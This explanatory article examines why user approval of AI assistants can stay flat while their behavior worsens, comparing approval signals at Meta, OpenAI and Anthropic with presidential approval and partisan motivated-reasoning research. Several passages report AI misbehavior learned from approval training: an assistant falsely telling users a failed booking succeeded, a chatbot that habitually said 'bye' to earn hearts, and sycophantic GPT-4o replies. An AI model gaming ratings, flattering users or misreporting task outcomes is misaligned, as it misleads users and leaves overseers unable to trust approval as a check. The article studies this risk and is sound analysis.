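# Why user approval of an AI assistant may stay flat as its behavior worsens

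## What is user approval, and what could keep it flat while behavior gets worse?

User approval of an AI assistant is any signal of how much people like it: a thumbs up, a choice between two answers, a survey score, or whether they keep using it. The companies behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI collect huge numbers of these signals and use them to train the next version and check on the current one. Checking this way works only if people like an assistant less when it misbehaves. Misbehavior here means anything the assistant does that harms or misleads the user or someone else, whether or not the user notices. There are several reasons to doubt that approval always falls when an assistant misbehaves. One is that some users grow attached to a particular assistant, perhaps as some voters do to a party.

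Approval can even rise while quality falls. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an A/B test at Meta, an experiment that gives randomly chosen users a different version of a product and compares the results. Meta ran three versions of its Meta AI chatbot and counted how often users put a heart on a reply. The version trained most strongly to earn hearts got 28% more of them than the ordinary version, but scored 16% lower for helpfulness on a separate automatic measure built from expert judgments. (The zero point of that measure is arbitrary, so the direction of the drop is clear but its size is hard to interpret.) The word "bye" also appeared in 2.8% of that version's replies, against 0.7% in the ordinary version, and in some conversations it said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had not left.

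### Who gives the signals, and what companies do with them

Users give thumbs and emoji reactions during ordinary use, but few people bother. Only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages got a heart. Those who do rate are not a random sample of users, and the mix can shift on its own. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, suggests that as models make fewer elementary mistakes, people who used to complain about them may have less reason to rate, so other kinds of conversation take up more of the data.

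In a side-by-side comparison, a person picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. That person is sometimes a user but often a paid annotator. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is Meta's account of how it trained chatty characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta used trained annotators' choices as its main training signal because data from real users stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. Annotators usually have no history with the character, so they have less reason than users to choose out of loyalty.

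Anthropic sometimes surveys users of its programming tool Claude Code by asking, "How is Claude doing this session?" The survey stores the rating without the conversation, so the company would learn from a falling score that something had gone wrong, but not what.

Retention, the share of users who come back, can be measured without asking anyone for a rating. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it checks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats their return as a sign of usefulness. But people also return out of habit, or because they know of no alternative. Retention is still related to ratings. Han and colleagues found that a rise of ten percentage points in a new user's rate of hearts went with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, while the same rise in thumbs down went with 7% lower odds.

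Companies use some of these signals to train models and others to monitor them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company tests a candidate model on a small number of users before launch and compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. It continues to monitor feedback after launch. It did so in April 2025, when a GPT-4o update that users had liked in testing proved markedly sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with and flattered people at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

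### From ratings to a change in behavior

Training an assistant on approval usually involves a second model, called a reward model, which learns from human ratings or choices to predict approval. Han and colleagues trained a fairly small language model to do this, using a million conversations with Meta AI that each ended in a reply the user had or had not given a heart. Given a conversation, the model estimates the probability of a heart.

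When the data are side-by-side choices, the reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and training adjusts the scores until this formula fits the choices people made as well as possible:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores mean an even chance. If A leads by two points, the formula predicts that A wins about 88% of the time.

The reward model then scores the assistant's replies in place of users, and training makes the assistant more likely to write replies like those that scored high and less likely to write replies like those that scored low. Repeating this over many prompts changes how the assistant behaves with everyone, including people who never rated anything. Approval is normally one score among several. In the Meta test, all three versions had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and differed only in the weight on hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or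 0.3.

This procedure doesn't measure why people approved. In Meta's data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart, since people tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat. Training then made the chatbot say "bye" habitually. The reward model still predicted hearts very well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. But it was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, so a company can have a very good measure of approval and learn almost nothing from it about whether replies are true.

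### Responsiveness and attachment

Responsiveness is how far approval falls when behavior worsens by a given amount. For example, if an assistant goes from inventing sources in 1% of its answers to 5%, and the share of ratings that are thumbs-up drops from 80% to 76%, approval has fallen four points in response to that change. Measuring responsiveness requires a measure of behavior that doesn't come from user ratings, which is usually hard to get.

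An average can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a lapse lowers approval by ten points among casual users and one point among devoted ones. Overall approval falls by 4.6 points if 60% of users are devoted, but by only 1.9 if 90% are. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to real ones. As the share of devoted users grows, overall approval can become much less sensitive to lapses, even if no individual user becomes more forgiving.

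A user is "devoted" in this sense if they feel attachment, a lasting bond with a model, persona or company that goes beyond its usefulness and may be part of how they see themselves. Heavy use alone doesn't qualify. Sharma and colleagues grade attachment separately from reliance. Their scale runs from a purely functional relationship, through pleasant routine, to treating the assistant as a substitute for human relationships. The highest grade is for users who say they no longer know who they are without it. Each grade is based on a single conversation, so it measures how strong a bond is better than how long it lasts.

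It also matters what the user is attached to. A model is a particular trained system, such as GPT-4o, and a user attached to it loses it when the company withdraws it. A persona is a character with a name and a manner, often with a backstory, and it can outlive the model underneath. Meta, for example, ran its social characters on eight successive model versions in the nine months after their launch. Someone attached to a company would follow it from one product to the next. In practice, attachment to a model and attachment to a persona can be hard to tell apart, because an assistant has a recognizable manner even when nobody has given it a character to play. Among Claude conversations with moderate or severe attachment, Sharma and colleagues found that the great majority of users were attached to the default assistant, and a minority to a character they had constructed.

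### Five explanations of a flat line

The simplest explanation for approval staying flat while an assistant's behavior gets worse is that users do not see the misbehavior. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with users simulated by a language model. The assistant had to book tickets and restaurant tables through a software tool, which kept returning an error that the users could not see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant admitted the failure. After training on those ratings, the assistant told users that the booking had gone through. Real users would presumably find out when they arrived at the restaurant, after their positive ratings had been recorded.

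Users may also see the behavior and like it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 54.6% of participants chose a sycophantic AI over a neutral one and a challenging one, compared with the third expected by chance. Participants who had talked to the sycophantic AI were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, so people can enjoy a behavior without seeing its downside. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found that users rated much less accurate personas no worse than the ordinary assistant. They may have missed the inaccuracy, or they may have enjoyed the agreement.

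Ratings from real use are similarly mixed. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated and identified those with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for instance because Claude confirmed a persecution story or scripted a message to a partner word for word. These conversations got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did conversations in which the user had visibly come to believe something false. But ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's words against their own values, which suggests that people do give lower ratings to harmful conversations once they recognize the harm. This finding is weaker than it looks, because the researchers identified such cases partly by the regret that users expressed.

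Users may also notice the misbehavior, dislike it and excuse it. For example, someone fond of an assistant might catch it inventing a source, blame a badly worded question or decide that rival assistants are worse, and leave their rating unchanged. Unlike a user who enjoys flattery, this user knows that something has gone wrong. No study has yet directly measured whether attached users forgive misbehavior that other users would punish.

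Approval may also stay flat because the users who mind the worse behavior have left. Counting only the people who stay causes survivorship bias, which can affect even standard metrics. Nie and colleagues report "engagement depth", which is total engagement divided by the number of users who engaged during the week of the test. If 60 heavy users send 20 messages a week and 40 light users send 5, depth is 14 messages per user. If a bad update drives away every light user, depth rises to 20, although total use has fallen by a seventh. Meta also reports "engagement breadth", which counts inactive users as zeros and would fall in this example. But its tests run for seven days, so someone who quit a month earlier would probably appear in neither figure.

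Finally, the rating may already have been near its maximum. If almost everyone gives the top score, users who were delighted and are now only content may keep giving it. A signal can also start too close to zero to fall much, as with hearts on 0.1% of messages. Even with a million prompts in each group of the Meta test, chance alone could explain a drop of up to about 9% in that rate.

Each explanation predicts something that a company or an outside researcher could look for:

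| Explanation | What one would observe if it were true |
|---|---|
| Users do not see it | Ratings drop once someone shows users what happened. Reviewers with the full record rate the same conversations lower than users did. |
| They see it and like it | Users describe the behavior accurately and still prefer it when they do not know which assistant produced it. Attached and unattached users respond alike. |
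| They see it and excuse it | Users admit the fault and keep their rating. Attached users forgive conduct in their own assistant that they mark down in a rival. |
| Those who mind have left | Approval holds among current users but falls in a fixed group that researchers follow from the start, leavers included. |
| The rating was near its limit | Most answers sit at one end of the scale. A finer scale or a side-by-side choice picks up the difference. |

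Users may keep approving of an assistant that is getting worse because they don't notice its errors, because they enjoy its flattery, or because they excuse its faults. Only the last explanation requires them to be attached to the assistant. The other two would keep ratings up even among first-time users, so flat approval alone doesn't show that users are loyal.

### Why presidents are a useful comparison

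AI assistants are too new to have a long record of approval through good times and bad, but American presidents have one. The standard question, in Gallup's *Presidential Approval Ratings* (2016), is whether people approve or disapprove of the way the president "is handling his job". Gallup ran 2,846 approval polls between August 1937 and December 2025, by the count in Marquette Law School's *Highest highs and lowest lows*, and kept the question's wording stable for decades. Gallup has ended the series, according to Axios' *Gallup's presidential approval ratings poll is ending after eight decades* (2026), but many other pollsters still ask about approval.

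Pollsters also ask people which party they support, so researchers can identify a loyal group in advance and compare it with everyone else. There is no settled counterpart to that group among users of an assistant. Every presidency also brings events that ought to move the rating, such as wars, recessions and scandals. Sometimes the rating moves a lot. George W. Bush's fell from 90% after the attacks of September 11, 2001 to 25% in October 2008.

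The comparison with presidential approval fits some of the five explanations better than others. National polls include a president's opponents as well as supporters, but an assistant's ratings come only from people who still use it, so survivorship bias is a far greater danger for assistants. A president's conduct is also in the news every day, whereas a false claim about a restaurant booking reaches one person. Presidential approval is therefore least informative about harm that nobody notices and most informative about how people excuse behavior they know about, though even then, applying findings about voters to users is an argument by analogy.

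## How far does a president's approval fall when things go badly?

Harry Truman's national approval rating fell from 87% to 22%, which Marquette Law School lists as the lowest in the Gallup series, while John F. Kennedy's never went below 56%. Users attached to an assistant are more comparable to members of the president's own party. Party members' approval also falls in bad times, though usually by less than their opponents' does, and it has fallen by 25 points or more under four presidents since the 1950s.

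### Supporters and opponents since 1953

Gracia and Kiley (2026), in *Trump's job approval rating is low by historical standards*, calculated yearly average approval by party for every president since Dwight Eisenhower. They used Gallup's polls up to 1993 and the Pew Research Center's after that. They counted only people who call themselves Republicans or Democrats, not independents who lean toward one party. The table gives the highest and lowest yearly averages, rounded to whole numbers.

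| President | Own party, highest year | Own party, lowest year | Other party, lowest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower | 93% | 82% | 37% |
| Kennedy | 87% | 79% | 39% |
| Johnson | 84% | 58% | 26% |
| Nixon | 85% | 53% | 13% |
| Ford | 68% | 66% | 34% |
| Carter | 72% | 46% | 24% |
| Reagan | 89% | 77% | 23% |
| G.H.W. Bush | 89% | 71% | 17% |
| Clinton | 86% | 72% | 18% |
| G.W. Bush | 92% | 63% | 8% |
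| Obama | 87% | 77% | 10% |
| Trump, first term | 89% | 83% | 4% |
| Biden | 87% | 72% | 4% |
| Trump, second term (to July 2026) | 87% | 81% | 5% |

The gap between the two parties' approval of the president has roughly doubled since Eisenhower. It averaged 39 points over his presidency, 52 over Reagan's, 67 over Obama's and 80 over Trump's first term. Supporters are about as approving as they were. On average 88% of Republicans approved of Eisenhower, and 84% have approved of Trump in his second term. The gap grew mainly because opponents' approval fell, from nearly half of Democrats for Eisenhower to 6% for Trump.

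That collapse among opponents helps explain why Trump's first-term rating was so steady. In Pew's polls it stayed between 36% and 44% for the first two years. His yearly average stayed between 83% and 89% among Republicans and between 4% and 8% among Democrats. Democrats had almost no approval left to withdraw, so bad news could lower the total only through Republicans and independents. Trump also had fewer lukewarm supporters to lose than most presidents, since he is the only one in the Gallup series who never reached 50%. The party averages for that term stop in August 2020, before his election defeat and the attack on the Capitol, so they omit what may have been the hardest test of his supporters' loyalty.

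### Do supporters react to bad news?

Yearly averages don't show why approval changed. In *The Aggregated Consequences of Motivated Reasoning*, Lebo and Cassino (2007) compared 604 months of Gallup approval ratings, from January 1955 to April 2005, with official figures for inflation and unemployment. They separated the answers of Republicans, Democrats and independents, and estimated how much each group's approval changed in the three months after good or bad economic news, under presidents of each party.

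A president's opponents reacted to three of the four kinds of economic news (inflation up, inflation down, unemployment up, unemployment down). The president's supporters showed no clear overall reaction to any of them. For example, when unemployment rose by one percentage point under a Democratic president, approval among Republicans was about ten points lower two months later, but approval among Democrats did not clearly change. Lebo and Cassino attribute the difference to motivated reasoning, or weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants.

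This does not prove that supporters never react. The study estimates effects only three months ahead, and Lebo and Cassino acknowledge that it could miss a slow loss of patience like the one Democrats had with Jimmy Carter. Some of the contrasts between parties are also weak. In the first month after a one-point rise in unemployment under a Republican president, approval fell by an estimated 4.2 points among Democrats and 2.6 among Republicans, but each estimate has a standard error of about two points, so the two groups may have reacted equally. By the third month, approval among Democrats had also recovered almost completely.

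Opponents didn't always react sensibly either. Republicans lowered their approval of Democratic presidents when unemployment rose, but they lowered it by a similar amount when unemployment fell. Lebo and Cassino looked for an error that would explain this but found none. They suggest that Republicans may have thought the president was working on the wrong problem or twisted good news to fit their dislike of him. A rating that moves a lot may therefore still be a poor guide to performance.

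Supporters did react to political events. Minor bad events lowered Republicans' approval of their own presidents by about seven points and Democrats' approval of theirs by about four. Under Republican presidents, such events hardly changed Democrats' approval, so supporters reacted more than opponents did. Lebo and Cassino attribute supporters' reaction to front-page events being harder to explain away than one economic statistic among many. If the same is true of AI assistants, a public scandal would lower attached users' approval more than a gradual rise in the error rate would.

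In *Motivated Reasoning, Public Opinion, and Presidential Approval* (2019), Donovan, Kellstedt and colleagues split approval from Reagan to Obama into ratings by the president's party and ratings by the other party, and compared both with people's assessments of the economy. Over time, approval became less closely tied to those assessments, first among opponents and later among supporters. Donovan and colleagues argue that polarization had increased motivated reasoning.

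In Lebo and Cassino's earlier study, opponents were the ones who responded to the economy. Both findings could be true, because the earlier results are averages over fifty years, and opponents may have responded for most of that time and then stopped. The two studies also measure the economy differently. A supporter who wants to keep approving may decide that the economy is doing fine. Approval and economic opinion would then still move together, even if neither had much to do with official statistics. Either way, a rating can stop responding because critics have made up their minds, as well as because supporters have.

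*Partisanship, Economic Assessments, and Presidential Accountability* (Ang, Reeves and colleagues, 2022) reports that party loyalty changes how people see the economy less than one might expect. It used surveys that questioned the same Americans up to eight times between September 2016 and January 2018, as the presidency passed from Obama to Trump. Respondents rated the economy as poor, only fair, good or excellent, a scale with three steps from bottom to top. Going from strong opponent to strong supporter of the party in power raised a person's rating of the national economy by 0.34 steps and of their own household's finances by 0.13. The same change raised approval of the president by 2.22 steps on a similar scale.

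Supporters and opponents had fairly similar views of the economy but rated the president very differently. Ang and colleagues find the similar views encouraging, because voters with a roughly accurate view of the economy can hold a president to account. But their result leaves open whether supporters who think the economy is bad will actually blame their own president. The large difference in approval suggests that party loyalty affects people's judgments of the president more than it affects their view of the facts.

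### Is there a level below which approval will not fall?

An approval floor is a level that a president's approval seems not to fall below because a loyal group keeps approving. Every series of ratings has a lowest point, so a low point alone isn't evidence of a floor. A rating that stays level while bad news continues would be better evidence.

Richard Nixon's approval among Republicans fell sharply and then nearly levelled off before he resigned. Its yearly average dropped from about 85% in 1972 to 67% in 1973, as the Watergate scandal grew, and to 53% in 1974. But the monthly figure was 53% or 54% from December 1973 to April 1974, and still 50% in July, just before his resignation. Lebo and Cassino think the number of people calling themselves Republicans was probably shrinking, so the same percentage represented fewer supporters. They also write that a president keeps a majority of his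 base even in the worst times, but in Carter's third year only 46% of Democrats approved of him on average.

During Trump's second term, his approval in the RealClearPolitics polling average fell from 50.5% a week after the January 2025 inauguration to 38.1% on December 1, 2026, according to *How Trump's approval rating changed 4 weeks after midterm loss* (Stanton, 2026). Stanton links the decline during 2026 to the cost of living, tariffs and the war with Iran.

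Some individual polls went lower. The polling firm YouGov found 32% approval on November 9–11, its lowest figure for either term (Stevenson, *Trump's approval rating keeps falling after midterm losses*, 2026). Ipsos (2026) also found 32%, in a survey for Reuters that ended on November 9. Another pollster, Verasight, found 31% (Political Wire, *Trump Approval Hits New Low*, 2026), and Pew had already found 30% at the start of October. By the end of November, YouGov's figure had risen to 37%. Since the RealClearPolitics average slipped by only a point during the month, much of that swing was probably sampling noise. When Gallup ended its series, Marquette Law School expected that new records would tend to come from outliers because no single standard was left.

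Trump's approval has fallen slightly below its first-term low. YouGov's lowest figure in that term was 34%, compared with 33% in August 2026 and 32% in November. Most of the decline in his second term came from his own side. Gracia and Kiley found that approval among Republicans and independents who lean Republican fell from 84% in February 2025 to 69% in July 2026, while approval among Democrats and those who lean Democratic fell only from 10% to 6%.

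Republicans were also more critical of some of the president's policies than of the president himself. In the Ipsos survey, 77% of them approved of his overall job performance and 81% of his handling of immigration, but only 61% approved of his handling of the economy, 50% of the cost of living and 46% of inflation. So at least 31% of Republicans approved of the president overall but not of his handling of inflation. Some may have been excusing a failure, while others may care more about immigration or think the other party would do worse. The narrower questions picked up a good deal of dissatisfaction that the overall question missed.

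### Which supporters stopped approving?

Many pollsters ask Republicans whether they belong to Trump's "Make America Great Again" movement, or MAGA. The answer separates a loyal core from the rest of the party. In August 2026, YouGov (2026) reported that about 60% of Republicans were MAGA supporters and about 30% were not. Since January, approval had gone from 94% to 92% in the MAGA group and from 60% to 51% in the other. If the groups kept the same size, each one's contribution to the decline among all Republicans is its share of the party multiplied by its drop in approval:

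MAGA Republicans: 0.6 × (94 − 92) = 1.2 points

Non-MAGA Republicans: 0.3 × (60 − 51) = 2.7 points

The smaller group therefore accounts for more than twice as much of the decline as the larger one. That ratio is uncertain because the samples of these groups are small. Fox News (2026), for example, reports margins of error of at least six points for MAGA and non-MAGA Republicans in its September poll, so YouGov's two-point change in the MAGA group could easily be chance. The longer trend is clearer, with approval among non-MAGA Republicans falling from 90% at the start of Trump's second term to 51% in August.

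How loyal the core looks also depends on who is counted in it. Fox News found 98% approval among MAGA Republicans and 53% among other Republicans. Marquette University's May poll (2026) instead divided Republicans by whether they had a favorable view of MAGA, a looser test than being a supporter. Approval was 93% among the 72% of Republicans who had a favorable view and 36% among the rest.

A more serious problem is that people can stop calling themselves MAGA. In an invented example, 56 of 60 MAGA Republicans approve of the president (93%), as do 18 of 30 other Republicans (60%). Five of the 56 then turn against the president and drop the label. The MAGA group now has 55 members, 51 of whom approve, which is still 93%. The other group has grown to 35, with the same 18 approving, so its approval has fallen to 51%. These figures look much like YouGov's real ones, but everyone who changed their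 mind came from the MAGA group. The calculation above would attribute the whole decline to the other 30 Republicans, none of whom changed their minds.

It is hard to tell whether this happened on a large scale in 2026. In YouGov's polls it probably didn't, at least on balance. Brookings' *MAGA Republicans won the party but may lose the future* (2026) reports that the MAGA share of Republicans in those polls rose from 38% in September 2022 to 62% in May 2026, and it was still around 60% in August. But the share can stay steady while some people leave and others join, and other polls suggest that people adopt and drop the label easily. *The MAGA Party* (2025) describes NBC polling in which the share of Republicans who said they were part of the movement rose from 55% to 71% in about five months around Trump's return to office. On a different NBC measure, reported in Newsweek's *Three Polls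 That Show Donald Trump is Losing His Base* (2025), the share who identified mainly with MAGA then fell by seven points between April and December 2025, to 50%. Among Hispanic people who had voted for Trump, the share calling themselves MAGA Republicans fell from 56% to 37% in less than a year, according to a Politico poll quoted in Political Wire's *That's How the Coalition Crumbles* (2026).

Following a group that people cannot leave avoids this problem. Someone who voted for Trump in 2024 remains a 2024 Trump voter whatever they think of him now, although some people may misreport how they voted. Approval in this group had fallen from 93% to 76% by late March 2026, according to YouGov's *Donald Trump net job approval drops to record low* (2026). YouGov's *Trump's net approval hits a new low* (2026) reports that about a quarter of them did not approve in late November. That is a drop of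 about 18 points from the original 93%, far more than the two points that MAGA Republicans lost between January and August. The group's approval hardly changed between March and November, while the president's overall rating fell to new lows. Those who still approved in March may have been harder to lose.

An even stricter test is to interview the same people more than once. *Donald Trump's approval rating erodes among his core coalition* (Stevenson, 2026) describes a study by the research company Prolific that did so before and after the midterm elections. Among Americans without a college degree, an important part of Trump's support, net approval (the share approving minus the share disapproving) was −34 in late October, −35 just before the vote and −42 after it. Prices and policies can't have changed much in those few days. Perhaps the defeat changed some people's minds by showing them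 how many others were unhappy. If so, approval can fall sharply some time after the conduct that people object to, and a company that considers only the date of the fall could misidentify the cause.

### A floor that can move

A president's approval floor depends on the share of the population that is loyal, so it drops when that share shrinks. Suppose 30% of adults are loyal and nine in ten of them approve whatever happens. Their approval keeps the president's rating at 27% or above. If a third of them lose their loyalty, the floor drops to 18%, even if nine in ten of those who remain loyal still approve.

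No one knows how low Trump's approval could fall, but how strongly people approve of him gives some idea. Political Wire's *How Low Can Trump Go?* (2026) cites an average from late November in which 18.9% strongly approved and 18.3% weakly approved. If all the weak approvers turned against him, his rating would be lower than Truman's worst. Strong approval doesn't always last either. Half of non-MAGA Republicans strongly approved of Trump in the first weeks of his second term, according to YouGov's *Who are the non-MAGA Republicans*, but only one in ten did in the Fox News poll of September 2026.

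## Why do loyal supporters excuse what they can see?

In the Ipsos survey, many Republicans disapproved of Trump's handling of inflation but still approved of him overall. Political psychologists often explain this kind of loyalty by motivated reasoning, in which people have a feeling about news before they think about it. If the news is unwelcome, they look harder for flaws in it, and if they find none, they may accept it and blame somebody else. Critics reply that people do change their minds when they see good evidence, and that those who are slow to do so may have sensible reasons.

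### Feeling first, then scrutiny

Taber and Lodge (2006) argue in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* that most political names and ideas are "hot", meaning they set off a feeling before any facts come to mind. Someone who hears Hillary Clinton's name likes or dislikes her before remembering that she was a senator. The feeling then influences which evidence the person looks for and how critically they read it. People mostly don't notice this and believe they are being fair.

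Taber and Lodge tested the idea in two experiments with 262 political science students at Stony Brook University. Each student did two tasks, one on gun control and one on affirmative action. In one task, students saw a grid of 16 hidden arguments, labeled only by the organization each came from, and could open eight. In the other, they rated the strength of eight arguments, four on each side. Taber and Lodge told the students to put their feelings aside and said they would have to explain the issue to other students.

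Students with strong views still rated arguments for their own side as stronger. When they could choose what to read, the most knowledgeable third took 70–75% of their arguments from groups they agreed with. Knowledgeable students and those with strong views also spent 25–50% longer reading arguments they disagreed with. In the second experiment, students also wrote down their thoughts, and almost all their thoughts about opposing arguments were criticisms. By the end, the most knowledgeable third held views on affirmative action about 27% more extreme than before, although they had all rated the same balanced set of arguments.

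The least knowledgeable students showed much less bias, which Taber and Lodge thought was because these students had fewer counterarguments available. If users of AI assistants are similar, experts may be better than novices at thinking of excuses for an assistant's error, such as that the prompt was ambiguous.

The experiments had no group that gave its views twice without reading anything in between, so some of the shift toward extreme views may have come from just thinking about the issue. The students were defending opinions on policy, and people may defend a politician or a product differently.

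### Accepting the facts and moving the blame

*How Getting the Facts Right Can Fuel Partisan Motivated Reasoning* (Bisgaard, 2019) describes four experiments in the United States and Denmark on how partisans respond to bad news that is too well established to dispute. Participants read either good or bad news about economic growth. Supporters and opponents of the government changed their view of the economy in the same way, but they credited their own party for good news and blamed others for bad news.

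Bisgaard also gave participants credible arguments for and against holding the government responsible. The arguments did little to reduce the bias, because people found the same argument more or less persuasive depending on whether the economic news was good or bad. When Bisgaard asked open-ended questions that didn't mention the government, people supplied suitable explanations themselves.

Ang and colleagues left open whether supporters who think the economy is bad will blame their own president for it. Bisgaard's experiments suggest they often won't.

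Blame is easier to shift when several people share responsibility. A president can blame Congress, the central bank or a foreign war for a bad economy, but has fewer people to blame for a scandal over his own conduct. That may partly explain why Republicans' approval of Nixon fell so far during Watergate. Users can also excuse an AI assistant's conduct by blaming the company instead of the model.

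Blame-shifting probably doesn't account for all the Republicans in the Ipsos survey. Those who disapproved of Trump's handling of inflation presumably blamed him for at least part of the problem, so they must have had another reason to approve of him overall.

### The point at which support turns

In *The Affective Tipping Point*, Redlawsk, Civettini and Emmerson (2010) asked whether supporters eventually stop making excuses for a candidate. They recruited 207 adults in eastern Iowa for a simulated presidential primary. Each participant registered as a Democrat or a Republican and had 25 minutes to learn about four invented candidates from that party by clicking on headlines that came and went on a screen. Participants rated each candidate from 0 to 100 after about 7, 13 and 20 minutes, and again after voting.

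The first poll identified each person's favorite. The computer then randomly assigned people to one of five groups. In four of them, the chance that a new piece of information about the favorite would clash with the participant's own views was 10%, 20%, 40% or 80%. A supporter of abortion rights, for example, might learn that their favorite opposed abortion. In the fifth group, the computer didn't change the candidates' positions, but people still came across some they disliked. The table covers the 189 people whose results Redlawsk and colleagues analyzed.

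| Chance of a clash set by the computer | Average share of clashing information people read | Change in the favorite's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.5% | Rose slightly |
| 10% | 24.2% | Rose slightly |
| 20% | 34.3% | No clear change |
| 40% | 39.3% | Fell |
| 80% | 74.6% | Fell |

Redlawsk and colleagues then fitted a curve to the amount of clashing information that people read. If *x* is the percentage of information that clashed, the favorite's rating differed from that of a candidate with no clashing information by about this many points:

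1.207*x* − 0.055*x*² + 0.0005*x*³

The curve rises to a peak about 7.5 points above its starting level when *x* is about 13. Redlawsk and colleagues call this peak the tipping point. After it, more bad news lowers the rating, which doesn't drop below its starting level until about 28% of the information clashes. So according to the curve, people who learned a few unwelcome things about their favorite candidate ended up liking the candidate more than people who learned none.

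Redlawsk and colleagues think this happens because people answer bad news by recalling what they like about the candidate. Participants who read a small amount of negative information remembered more good things about their favorite than those who read none. They also took about 10% longer to read unwelcome items than welcome ones. As bad news accumulated, people reported more distress and found the choice harder. Redlawsk and colleagues suggest that anxiety eventually made people pay closer attention and revise their opinion, though they acknowledge their data can't establish this. Among those who read the most negative information, fewer than one in five voted for their original favorite.

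The evidence for the early rise is weak. The three groups with the least negative information did not differ reliably, and the part of the formula that produces the rise misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.09). The exact position of the tipping point is also doubtful. The 20% and 40% groups read nearly the same share of unwelcome information, 34% and 39%, yet only the 40% group's ratings clearly fell. It is safer to conclude that support fell only after a lot of bad news.

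The percentages themselves shouldn't be applied to presidents or AI assistants. Participants had known their favorite for seven minutes, and all the candidates belonged to the participant's own party. Redlawsk and colleagues expect committed partisans in a general election to need much more bad news, but did not test this. Most of the bad news was also about policy disagreements rather than misconduct.

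Serious misbehavior by an AI assistant may make up a tiny share of what any one user sees. If approval depends mainly on the share of bad experiences, an assistant that gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 500 could keep its ratings for a long time. Users might instead react strongly to a single serious incident. The experiment doesn't show which is more likely, because it varied how much bad news people read, not how serious the news was.

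### Do people move with the evidence?

If bad news often made supporters more loyal, approval would be a misleading warning sign, because it could rise as an assistant's behavior worsened. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, looked for this effect in three large experiments and did not find it. They divided participants by their existing opinion, randomly assigned them to different evidence, and checked whether either group's opinions moved away from the evidence it saw.

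The first experiment questioned 2,122 Americans about gun control shortly after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, when feelings about the issue were strong. Some saw graphs suggesting that gun control doesn't work. The graphs lowered support among people who had favored stricter laws by about eight points, from 93%, but had little effect on opinions about specific policies. In the second experiment, 1,170 people watched videos about the minimum wage. Supporters of a higher minimum who watched two videos against it named a figure about $1.70 an hour lower than those who watched one video from each side.

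In the third experiment, 683 people received invented research reports on whether the death penalty reduces crime. Replacing two reports that it fails with two reports that it works raised belief in its effectiveness by about one point on a seven-point scale, among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty. But it raised support for the death penalty by only about 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents. As in Bisgaard's experiments, people changed their factual beliefs more readily than the judgment that might have followed from them.

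Across the three experiments, 23 of the 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the evidence, though only 11 were statistically significant. Guess and Coppock note that a few individuals could have moved against the evidence without this showing up in an average. They also note that the early rise in Redlawsk and colleagues' experiment is too small to distinguish from zero.

These results count against the idea that criticism usually backfires. They are weaker evidence on whether loyal supporters respond enough. Someone who lowers their rating by one point when a neutral observer would lower it by ten has still moved in the right direction. The experiments were also about policies, and people may find it easier to change their opinion of the minimum wage than of a president they voted for.

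### When doubting bad news is reasonable

A supporter who barely reacts to a bad report may simply have good reason to doubt it. Suppose two people read that an AI assistant has deceived a user, and that such reports are four times as likely to appear if the assistant is untrustworthy as if it is trustworthy. One reader has used it for two years without trouble and thinks there is a 5% chance that it is untrustworthy. The other has never used it and puts the chance at 50%. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, each should multiply their odds by four:

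odds after the report = odds before the report × 4

The newcomer's estimate rises from 50% to 80%, while the long-time user's rises only from 5% to 17%. The long-time user's estimate rises less because it started lower, not because of any attachment to the assistant. Two more independent reports would bring it to 77%. A good record therefore justifies waiting for more evidence, but not ignoring the evidence as it accumulates.

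Taber and Lodge have some sympathy with this defense. A person who has thought carefully about an issue may be right to trust that thinking over a new claim, especially if the claim comes from a political opponent with something to gain. But they argue that sound updating requires people to judge new evidence separately from what they already believe. If the long-time user dismisses every bad report because it must be wrong about such a good assistant, no number of reports will change the user's opinion.

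People may also trust their own side's sources for reasons that have little to do with loyalty. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* (2024) argues that partisans often believe their own side because they think it knows more about the relevant facts and has the right values. They may be wrong about this, but they are still trying to be accurate.

It is therefore hard to prove that someone is reasoning from a motive. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that the usual study designs often can't support the claim. Suppose researchers show everyone the same critical report about a Republican president, and Republicans find it less convincing than Democrats do. Republicans may want the report to be false, but they may also have read different news beforehand or have less trust in the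 source. Randomly choosing who reads the report doesn't help, because these differences come with being a Republican. To isolate the motive, researchers have to randomize which side people are on.

*Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation* (Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,411 American adults. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, participants took a fake personality test that randomly assigned them to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. They then judged whether statements were true, such as one that Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece. Because the assignment was random, members of Team Spain had no more reason than anyone else to think well of Spain.

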